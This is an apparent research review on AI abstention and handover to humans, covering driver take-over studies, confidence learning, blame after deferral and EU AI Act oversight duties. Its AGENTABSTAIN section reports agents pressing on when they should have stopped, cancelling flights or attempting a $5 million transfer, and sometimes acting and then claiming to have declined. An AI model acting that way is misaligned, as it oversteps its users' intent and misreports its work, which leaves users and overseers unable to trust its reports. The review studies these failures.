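Participants in the financial experiment received no feedback, so they could not discover that the adviser was abstaining at random. With feedback, people might learn whether a system's abstentions are informative. The closest evidence comes from *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), which studied how people learn to interpret an AI's confidence scores.

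In each of 50 rounds, the 200 participants briefly saw moving coloured dots, then read which colour the AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it was. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately learned whether their answer was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

| How the AI's confidence related to its accuracy | Correct, first 10 rounds | Correct, last 10 rounds |
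|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: lower confidence meant higher accuracy | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough, but they found it much harder to correct for reversed confidence scores. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of participants still scored 60% or less over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

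Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If the AI reports confidence *c*, a person believes it has probability *v* of being right, where:

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is the weight they give to its confidence. At 50% confidence, the last term is zero, so *b* alone determines the belief. Participants began with an average *b* of 0.6, so they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. After each round, they adjusted *b* and *w* in proportion to the gap between *v* and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). People who learned to use the reversed scores ended with a negative *w*. Those who did not ended with a *w* near zero, so they had largely stopped using the scores.

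Abstention would be harder to learn from, because it gives people no answer to check. On this model, neither *b* nor *w* would change after an abstention. People could still learn that the system's answers are reliable from the cases it does answer, but they would not see how often the withheld answers would have been wrong. They could learn that the system abstains on hard cases by tracking their own mistakes on those cases, but only if they found out the results.

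Many professionals learn late, or never, how their cases turned out. A radiologist may not hear whether a patient she cleared was later found to be ill. Even with prompt feedback, a mistaken first interpretation may persist, as it did for many people who saw the reversed scores. If a clinician takes a missing score to mean that the patient is healthy, she may need many unambiguous results to correct that belief.

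## What happens when a system already at work stops and hands over to a person?

When a chatbot abstains, the person who asked is usually at the screen and knows what she wanted to know. But a mid-task handover can come when the person is busy with something else. A car may signal its driver to take over the steering while she is reading. A software agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or a booking site) may stop halfway through changing a trip that its user hasn't thought about for an hour. In either case, the person has to work out what the system has done, what is happening now and what could go wrong next.

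Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is happening around them situation awareness, and divide it into perceiving, understanding and projecting. A driver perceives brake lights ahead, understands that the traffic has stopped and projects that she will reach it in a few seconds. If she has been watching a film while the car drives itself, she has to do all three after the car signals her to take over.

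### How a car hands over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may do other things until the car sends a take-over request, a signal to resume driving.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on what happens next. The driver puts down what she is doing, looks at the road, works out the situation and acts. Her take-over time runs from the request to her first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time budget runs from the request to the point where the car can no longer cope, for instance because it reaches an obstacle. Liang and colleagues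 call the difference the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − take-over time

A driver who needs 3 seconds of a 7-second budget has a buffer of 4 seconds. If she needs more than 7 seconds, the buffer is negative and the car reaches its limit before she acts. At 120 km/h, the car travels about 230 metres in 7 seconds.

Most studies use a driving simulator. Participants let the simulated car drive while they read, watch a video or talk on the phone. The car then signals them to take over, often because crashed vehicles are blocking the lane. The simulator records when they first steer or brake. Researchers judge how well they drive afterwards by measuring how sharply they brake and swerve, how far they stray from the lane and how close they come to a collision.

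### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows differences between conditions in the same experiment, averaged across experiments.

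| Comparison | Change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The last result comes from five or fewer studies.

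Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. The average take-over time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with 15 seconds to spare may check her mirrors and adjust her seat first, so a long take-over time can mean that the driver is being careful.

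Distraction slowed drivers mainly when it occupied their hands. Tasks that involved listening or heavy mental effort had no significant effect on take-over time. Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. These results cover only take-over time. A driver deep in thought may grab the wheel as fast as anyone else but understand less of what she sees. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, another meta-analysis, also found longer take-over times after activities that occupied the hands, blocked the view of the road, or were unlike driving.

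Practice made drivers one second faster at their second takeover. In many experiments, each participant takes over several times, so the average times probably understate how long a driver would need if she had not had to take over in months. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, even though they are the most likely to crash.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also reports that drivers take longer to take over when they have a longer time budget. But it associates urgent requests with 36.7% longer take-over times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found shorter times in urgent situations. The two reviews may be measuring different things. Zhang and colleagues based their urgency ratings partly on the time budget, so their urgency result partly repeats the finding that drivers take longer when they have more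 time. Their within-experiment comparisons of time budgets are the better evidence, because only the budget differed between conditions.

### Reacting quickly and driving well

Take-over time is a poor measure of safety on its own, a point that *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also makes. Liang and colleagues report that tight time budgets lead to quick take-overs and poor driving afterwards, because drivers overreact. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* also found that shorter take-over times went with harsher braking and swerving. These findings don't show that reacting quickly makes people drive badly, since an obstacle 50 metres ahead calls for both a fast response and hard braking.

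*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes studies in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands on the wheel sooner but did not always take over sooner or drive better afterwards. Mental load and stress seemed to matter more than awareness. A driver may know where every nearby car is and still brake too hard because she has too much to think about at once.

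People can still drive poorly after they have resumed control. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, describes simulator studies in which drivers who had just used automation responded later and swerved more aggressively than usual. Longer periods of automation seemed to make this worse.

Giving drivers more time to take over helps, but only up to a point. Experiments have often given them 7 seconds, though drivers show low situation awareness with that amount of time. The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. Giving drivers much longer improves safety little, and they may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Take-over times also vary widely, and a minority of drivers are much slower than average, so a time limit based on the average would leave them too little time.

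### Handovers on real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' synthesis used a real car. In *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), 30 people each received four requests to take over on public roads, each after five or six minutes of automated driving. They were already looking at the road ahead for 38% of the requests. For 72%, they looked at the instrument panel before putting their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator and switching off the automation. Everyone had switched it off within 10 seconds. Drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with how many requests they had already received.

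This is reassuring about ordinary handovers, but 120 requests are too few to reveal rare failures. Ten seconds would also be too long for many of the emergencies that researchers simulate.

Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 take-overs reported by four car manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. This is much shorter than the average in Zhang and colleagues' mostly simulator-based studies, and Liang and colleagues treat the gap as a difference between real cars and simulators. But manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained to watch the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary driver who is reading would take over.

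A driver can respond promptly and still misunderstand what the car is doing. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 people on a Gothenburg highway in a car that offered manual driving and Level 2 and Level 3 automation. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3. Some participants were confused about which mode the car was in after Level 3 ended, and some switched off Level 2 by accident. The sample is too small to estimate how common these errors are, but the study suggests that a handover message should state what the system will still do as well as ask the person to act.

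### Do software agents know when to stop?

A car's take-over request is only useful if the car detects that it needs help, and the same is true of a software agent's request. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and stop or ask for clarification on the other. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version where the agent should stop, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

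An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped.

The agents were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool and worst at noticing conflicting evidence. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned information that should have made the agent stop. The agents declined or asked for clarification about as often when a task would change something (63%) as when it required only a report (62%).

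| What the agent did when it should have stopped | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no critical action and said it was stopping, or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action but did not say it was stopping | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without a warning | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then said it had declined | 2.6% |

An agent that stops without saying so does no immediate damage, but its user may assume the job is finished. It is rarer, but worse, for an agent to take an action and then say it did not, because the user has no reason to look for that action. This happened in about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that would have changed something.

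Stopping too late can leave the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A careful agent would have checked the new booking first. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

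Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and used language models to generate the tasks and judge the agents' final messages. Three human reviewers each rated at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs as well designed, so faulty tasks probably explain only a small part of the failures. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. Among the models it covered, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families completed more tasks but stopped less reliably.

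### What people do after a clarifying question

An agent that lacks a detail can ask the user for it and then continue. The user briefly takes back one decision, then has to judge the finished work. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect that judgement. The study gave 180 adults three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions before answering and answered the other half immediately.

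Each decision came with three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Each participant saw three answers. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, the lock in the smart lock task had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it herself, then recommend a lock that she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

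| Measure | Answered at once | Asked two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the error | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for pointing out the error. The two groups reported similar trust in the assistant.

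The questions made people more willing to accept answers, without making them noticeably better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and by 13 points for those with an error. Whether this is harmful depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. If 5 of every 100 answers contained an error and people behaved as they did here, the questions would lead them to accept about 14 more correct answers and fewer than one more wrong one. One wrong answer about a large payment could still outweigh the time saved.

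The extra risk was greatest on topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of answers whose error concerned one of those topics, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes the topic feel settled. But the assistant also tailored those parts of the answer to the participant's preferences, and chose at random where it had not asked. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting an answer that fits one's preferences. Tailoring may also explain part of the rise in acceptance of correct answers, since people who had answered questions asked for fewer changes based on taste.

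People did not always act on the problems they noticed. Participants who later said they had noticed the specific error still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, and those who said they had only suspected a problem accepted it 90% of the time. Participants gave these reports after the researchers had explained the errors, so some may have overstated what they had noticed.

The errors were relatively easy to find, because the requirements were on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error that contradicted the answer's sources. The decisions had no real consequences for the participants, however, and people spending their own money might check more carefully.

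### Asking permission

When an agent requests permission, it asks the user to approve an action it has already chosen, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The agent then carries on, so the user doesn't have to take over the work. The request protects her only if she considers it, and she may stop doing so if requests are frequent and the actions are nearly always harmless.

The findings on alert fatigue suggest that the number of requests matters, but inattention has different consequences here. A doctor who dismisses a reminder without reading it continues with her own plan, whereas a user who clicks "approve" without reading lets the agent carry out its plan, including any mistake in it.

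The share of bad requests a user refuses shows better than the approval rate whether approval has become automatic. If 97 of an agent's 100 requests are sensible, a careful user approves 97 and an inattentive one approves all 100, so their approval rates are almost the same, but only the careful user refuses the three bad requests. Response time is also ambiguous, since people may answer later requests faster because they recognise them or have stopped reading. Drivers also took over faster the second time, but that alone doesn't show whether they took over better.

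Developers can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask only before actions that change something. In Liu and colleagues' test environments, only 176 of the 541 tools could change anything, and the rest looked up or checked information. But a request about a single action can leave out what the user needs to know. For example, "Cancel the outbound flight?" looks harmless to someone who has just asked for a different flight. She can decide better if the agent first checks the alternatives and tells her that no window seat is available.

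### What carries over from driving to office work

The driving studies don't measure how well office workers take over from software agents, so applying their findings to offices is a matter of judgement. Office workers probably also need to rebuild situation awareness, and this may be harder for them than for drivers, who can look up and see the road, because an agent's earlier actions may be scattered across emails, files and bookings. The agent's handover message should therefore list what it has done, what remains and what it cannot undo.

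Confusion about who is in control should also carry over from driving. A user who receives a question from an agent may not know whether it is waiting for her reply or still working. Switching from an unrelated task will probably slow office workers too, and the speed of their reply will be a poor measure of how well the handover went, just as it is when drivers take the wheel.

The figures in seconds from driving should not carry over to office work. Handheld devices slow drivers largely because drivers have to move their hands back to the wheel, which hardly matters to someone already at a keyboard. A sound that saves a driver 1.4 seconds could prevent a crash, but in an office it may only interrupt someone who could have replied an hour later. The closest parallel in driving to an office handover is a planned one, such as before a motorway exit. *When there is no rush to take over* describes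 planned handovers as giving drivers time to restore their awareness at their own pace.

Office workers have that time only if the agent can wait safely. A car on a motorway keeps moving while its driver works out what to do, but an agent that has not yet cancelled a flight can usually wait until the next day for an answer. But once the agent has cancelled the flight, the remaining seats may sell out while its user is asleep.

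## Who is held responsible when the AI has left the decision to a person?

Suppose a model defers on a photograph of a mole, a dermatologist judges the mole harmless, and it turns out to be a melanoma. A survey could show whom people blame for the mistake, but not whether the dermatologist deserves the blame, because most people might be blaming the wrong person. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, credit the philosopher T. M. Scanlon with this distinction between holding someone responsible and that person being responsible.

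After a deferral, the person who made the final decision can easily be held responsible for conditions that someone else set. Everyone can see who made the decision, but few people know who chose which cases would reach her or how long she would have for each.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that a person is morally responsible only if she acted freely, with some control over the outcome, and understood what she was doing. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) defines the ability to control an outcome as having the competence, skill and opportunity, which includes enough time.

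Suppose a clinician in an emergency department has two minutes to decide after her software defers on a chest X-ray without giving a reason. She has the skill to read the image, but she can't compare it with older ones or phone a colleague. She knows that a patient with untreated pneumonia can die. She doesn't know whether the software deferred because the image is poor, the evidence conflicts or the patient is unlike those in the training data.

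Not being told why the software abstained is a weaker excuse for a clinician than not having enough time. A clinician who works without AI gets no such explanation either, and she is still responsible for her diagnoses. The missing explanation excuses a clinician only if it misleads her, for instance if she takes a blank result to mean that the software found no disease. Lack of time is a better excuse because some diagnoses take more than two minutes, however good the clinician is.

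She may still have some control. If she could have kept the patient under observation but sent him home, she is partly responsible for what happens to him. If the hospital's rules left her no such option, most of the responsibility lies with whoever set the two-minute limit. But if she had spent the previous half hour chatting while the case waited, the shortage of time would be her own fault.

### The moral crumple zone

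Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and so protects the people inside. In this comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases closely resembles a deferral. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected and left the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

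The official French report found several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback they got from the aircraft's systems. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish attributes this pattern partly to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the plane then crashes, only the pilot can have failed under that standard. The usual way of scoring abstaining models has a similar effect, because a mistake on a deferred case counts only against the person.

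Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the fault. A clinician who receives a deferral notice is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because the notice is evidence that she knew the decision was hers.

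Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, so it shows that moral crumple zones occur but not how common they are. The Air France pilots made a serious error that, by Elish's account, they should have had the knowledge and time to correct. They deserved some of the blame, but the news coverage gave them too much of it.

### Returning authority to an accountable person

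Others think deferral rightly leaves the decision to a person. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because holding a machine accountable does not serve justice in the same way. A dermatologist, for example, can explain her decision to a patient, apologise for it and lose her licence over it.

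Deferral may also help with what philosophers call the responsibility gap. Systems that learn for themselves can cause harm that neither their makers nor their users could foresee or control, so it may be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. If a person makes the decisions the AI is unsure about, the patient has someone to ask about them.

The two views can be reconciled, because Elish objects to responsibility without control, while the argument for returning authority assumes that control comes with it. A radiologist who reads deferred scans at her own pace and can order another scan has both authority and control. The Air France pilots had the authority but were badly prepared to use it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they fly. A clinician who now sees only deferred cases may similarly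 lose practice.

### Whom people blame after a handover

Beckers and colleagues studied how the public judges a person who has just received control by having 250 people read about a crash. In every version, a car had driven itself successfully for a long time before it reached a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to take over, and the car crashed.

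Each participant read one version, in which the driver had been watching the road, distracted for a few seconds, or distracted for longer. Some distracted drivers had chosen to do something else, such as read the news, and the others had let their minds wander. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer on 100-point scales.

Participants held the driver mainly responsible. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below the driver's. They understood that distraction made drivers less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. But participants who thought the driver was less able to avoid it did not hold her less responsible, and they did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer.

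Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because responsibility should fall when ability falls. Their criticism is too harsh where drivers caused their own inability by choosing to read the news, but it is fairer in the other cases. Drivers whose minds had wandered got about as much blame as those who had chosen a distraction. Drivers who had watched the road throughout got only about 10 points less blame than distracted ones, although they too had to react at once.

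The study had no version in which the car kept control and crashed by itself, so it cannot show how much blame the handover moved to the driver. In other studies that Beckers and colleagues review, people shift the blame to the car or its manufacturer when the car has no steering wheel, pedals or other means for the driver to override it. People may therefore care more about whether someone had the means to act, which a deferral always provides, than about whether she had time to use them.

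### How much of the blame goes to the AI?

Lima and colleagues compared AI systems with people in the same role. In two experiments, with 200 and 194 participants, each person read about eight real defendants from Broward County, Florida, who were awaiting a bail decision. In the first experiment, an AI program or a human adviser recommended granting or denying bail, and a judge always followed the advice. In the second, an AI program or a human judge made the decision alone. Participants also read whether each defendant had committed another crime within two years.

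They then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Each statement expressed a different sense of responsibility, such as having the authority to prevent further offences or deserving blame for one.

| Sense of responsibility | Ratings of people compared with AI |
|---|---|
| Having the task, authority, skills or obligation | At least 0.2 points higher for people |
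| Having to justify the advice or decision | 0.17 points higher for human advisers, no significant difference for decision-makers |
| Causing the outcome, deserving blame, owing compensation | No significant difference |
| Deserving praise | No significant difference for advisers, 0.46 points higher for human decision-makers |

Participants therefore thought that the job belonged more to people than to AI, but blamed both about equally when it went wrong. The first result gives some support to the view that deferral returns authority to the right place. Lima and colleagues never asked about a judge who followed an AI adviser's advice, so the second result does not show that people would blame the adviser as much as the judge. Nor does the experiment test the theory of the moral crumple zone, which predicts that the judge would get most of the blame.

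Blame and compensation also received the lowest ratings, for both people and AI. Participants may have blamed the court, the government or the defendant instead. The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population, so other groups might judge these cases differently.

### How responsible people feel

The person who takes over a case may judge her own responsibility differently than others do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied this with 274 people who watched ten videos of flights by an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into difficulty and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. A simulated AI greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants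 had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

On the first nine flights, the remaining actions always included the correct one. On the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for that crash.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those in the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the number of available actions explained about 36% of the variation in how responsible people felt. It explained about 21% of the variation in whether they felt they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, but only 6% in whether they felt they had foreseen or understood it. Restricting people's choices therefore seems to have affected their sense of control more than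 their sense of knowledge.

Faas and colleagues state in their summary that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups. But their detailed results report a significant difference between the groups with one and six available actions, although it was much smaller than the difference in people's own sense of responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

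Only the group with a single available action made more accurate decisions than the others. In this task, that restriction improved safety but also made people feel less responsible, while milder restrictions had neither effect. The participants were not drone experts and their choices had no real consequences, so professionals may react differently.

A deferral leaves every option open, which is the opposite of what this AI did. None of the groups had an AI that abstained. The group with six available actions came closest, and its results suggest that people will feel responsible for what follows a deferral. But these participants may have thought the AI had checked all six actions and found none unsafe, which is not what a deferral means.

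People can also feel responsible for something they could not have prevented. Participants with two or more options felt more responsible for the last crash than those with one, even though no action would have avoided it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which give people no real way to prevent harm. A clinician who has two minutes for a diagnosis that takes ten has little more than a pseudo-choice, but she may feel guilty for years if she gets it wrong.

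### Do people judge silence less harshly than a wrong answer?

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less harshly than harm caused by action. Someone with this bias would think worse of a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug than of one who withholds a lifesaving drug, even if both were equally careless. If people judge AI the same way, they will be harder on a model that calls a melanoma harmless than on one that abstains and leaves a dermatologist to make the same mistake. Developers would then have a reason to make models abstain even when an answer would be safer for patients.

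A theory of blame by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, which Lima and colleagues use to explain their results, suggests that an abstaining model would receive little blame. In this theory, people first ask whether someone caused the harm. If the harm was unintended, they ask whether that person should and could have prevented it. The dermatologist's decision comes between the model's abstention and the harm, and the model's low confidence suggests that it could not have helped much.

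People might be less forgiving if they learned that the model had rated melanoma as 70% likely before a confidence rule hid its answer. In that case the model could have helped, and people might blame whoever chose the rule.

People may be less willing to excuse inaction by a machine than by a person. According to Lima and colleagues, an earlier study by Malle and others found that people blamed robots more than humans for failing to take the utilitarian action, the one with the best overall result. This finding may not apply to abstention, because a robot in a moral dilemma can choose between known outcomes, whereas a model that abstains for lack of confidence has no reliable answer to give.

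The experiments on bail decisions, cars and drones do not show whether omission bias extends to abstention, because none compared an AI that gave a wrong answer with one that gave no answer.

The bias could also affect the person who takes over. A clinician who expects less blame for withholding a treatment than for giving the wrong one may do nothing when she is unsure. Jabbour and colleagues' results offer little support for this idea, because the clinicians in their study missed more needed treatments after a deferral but did not give fewer unneeded ones.

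### When should a system suspend judgement?

Blame is a poor guide to when a system should abstain, since a developer can avoid blame by leaving every hard decision to someone else. Philosophers have long asked when a person should suspend judgement, that is, neither believe nor disbelieve a claim. In *Abstaining machine learning*, Schuster (2025) compares suspending judgement with abstention in AI and distinguishes two grounds for abstention.

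A system may abstain because a case is an outlier, meaning that it is too different from the system's training data, as when a model that identifies dog breeds is shown a photograph of a cat. It may also abstain because a case is ambiguous, such as a dog with features of two breeds. According to Schuster, an outlier gives the system a positive reason to abstain, while in an ambiguous case abstention is a fallback because the evidence does not favour any one answer enough.

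The distinction between outliers and ambiguous cases matters to the person who takes over. An outlier, such as a picture of a cat, may be easy for her to recognise, while an ambiguous case is likely to be hard for her too. A deferral notice that gave the AI's reason for abstaining would help her understand the situation, and so help meet the knowledge condition for responsibility.

Whether a medical system should abstain depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as on the evidence. Schuster cites the view that people should suspend judgement when their evidence on balance supports neither a claim nor its negation. If a mole is 70% likely to be harmless, the evidence favours "harmless", but under Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, the model should abstain. In Schuster's example of a model that classifies tumours, the developer can account for harm by setting different penalties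 for different diagnoses.

Schuster also asks whether an abstaining system suspends judgement. In what she calls an attached system, a separate component decides whether to abstain, often after the model has chosen an answer, as in selective prediction. Schuster argues that this is not suspended judgement, because the model has already answered the original question. In a merged system, abstaining is one of the model's possible outputs, and the model learns during training when to choose it. She considers this closer to suspended judgement.

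Schuster prefers merged systems partly because they can explain their abstentions better. In an experiment she describes, Thulasidasan and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of a model's training images and added a smudge to each of them. The model learned to abstain when it saw the smudge, and a heat map showed that the smudge had led it to abstain. An attached system can usually report only that its confidence was too low.

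A clinician with two minutes would probably learn more from a highlighted area on an X-ray than from a confidence score. But Schuster acknowledges that some attached systems can show which features support each possible answer, which might help just as much. Her argument is theoretical, so we can't tell from it which kind of explanation leads to better decisions.

### Epistemic humility in medicine

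In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma argue that medical AI should display epistemic humility, which is the disposition to recognise the limits of one's knowledge and the willingness to admit them to others. They accept that a machine cannot have virtues, because it has no consciousness or moral agency. But they argue that designers can make it encourage humility in doctors, for example by having it point out missing patient data or ask doctors to justify their judgements.

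They also propose that AI systems mark a "scope boundary" when a recommendation depends on the patient's own experience. This gives a system a reason to abstain other than low confidence. A model might predict accurately how long a frail patient would live after an operation, but whether she should have it also depends on how she wants to spend that time. She and her doctor should make that decision even if the model's prediction is better than the doctor's.

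Starke and colleagues argue that when a system has good grounds for certainty, an overly cautious output can be as misleading as an overconfident one. They also argue that humility is valuable only in a competent system. Schuster expects people to become sceptical of a system that abstains too often.

### Shifting the burden without reducing the risk

An abstention may look humble without making patients any safer. Suppose the cases in the earlier invented example, where a model defers 200 of 1,000, are all moles. The table shows who makes the mistakes when the dermatologist is right on 70% of the deferred cases and when she is right on 58%.

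| Mistakes made by | Model answers every case | Deferral, dermatologist 70% right | Deferral, dermatologist 58% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Dermatologist | 0 | 60 | 84 |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 124 |

Deferral removes two-thirds of the model's mistakes in both cases, so the model's record alone would show the same improvement. But at 58% the total number of mistakes rises, and the dermatologist is accountable for 84 of them. If most of the deferred patients belonged to one group, most of the extra mistakes would also affect that group.

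Patients can hold a person to account for a mistake in a way they can't hold a machine, which is a reasonable argument for deferral when both make about the same number of mistakes. The argument is weaker when deferral leads to more wrong diagnoses, and weakest when the dermatologist makes those mistakes because she has too little time. The patient can then blame her, but the person who set the time limit may deserve more of the blame, whatever a court decides about liability.

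A hospital can check whether deferral reduces mistakes by adding the mistakes made on deferred cases to the model's own. If the total has not fallen, the hospital could give the dermatologist more time or send the hardest cases to a colleague who has more time. If neither helps, the hospital needs another reason to have the model abstain, such as that the decision depends on what the patient wants.

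## How does the law treat an AI system that abstains or defers?

Few laws mention abstention. The European Union's main rules on AI, automated decisions and defective products concern systems that produce an output, and no court seems to have ruled on a system that withheld one. Some points are settled, including a bank's duties to an applicant when software alone refuses her a loan, but others depend on how far courts will extend rules about outputs to cases where the system gave none.

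### Does deferral count as human oversight?

The most detailed duties in the EU AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. Some duties apply to the provider, which develops the system, and others to the deployer, such as the hospital or bank that uses it.

The duties that matter most for deferral are in Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, and none of them applies yet. An amending regulation postponed them with effect from 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The new dates cover the sections containing all three articles, according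 to the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor its operation, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

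Deferral alone does not seem to meet these requirements. A dermatologist who sees only the deferred moles cannot correct the model's confident mistakes. Article 14 covers the system's whole operation, so someone must also be able to detect and reverse errors in the answers it gives. A provider could reply that oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, and that checking a sample of the answered cases is enough. The wording allows that argument, and there are no rulings on it.

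When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for instance from a camera image, Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. This is almost the opposite of deferral, in which people handle the cases the system leaves unanswered.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on "the output produced by a high-risk AI system". This clearly covers a doctor who follows a wrong prediction, but it may not cover one who sees no prediction and takes the blank to mean that the patient is healthy, as some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have done. A deferral notice is arguably an output, since the system generates it and it influences the decision. If it isn't, the duties to explain the system's limitations could still require training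 on what a blank means.

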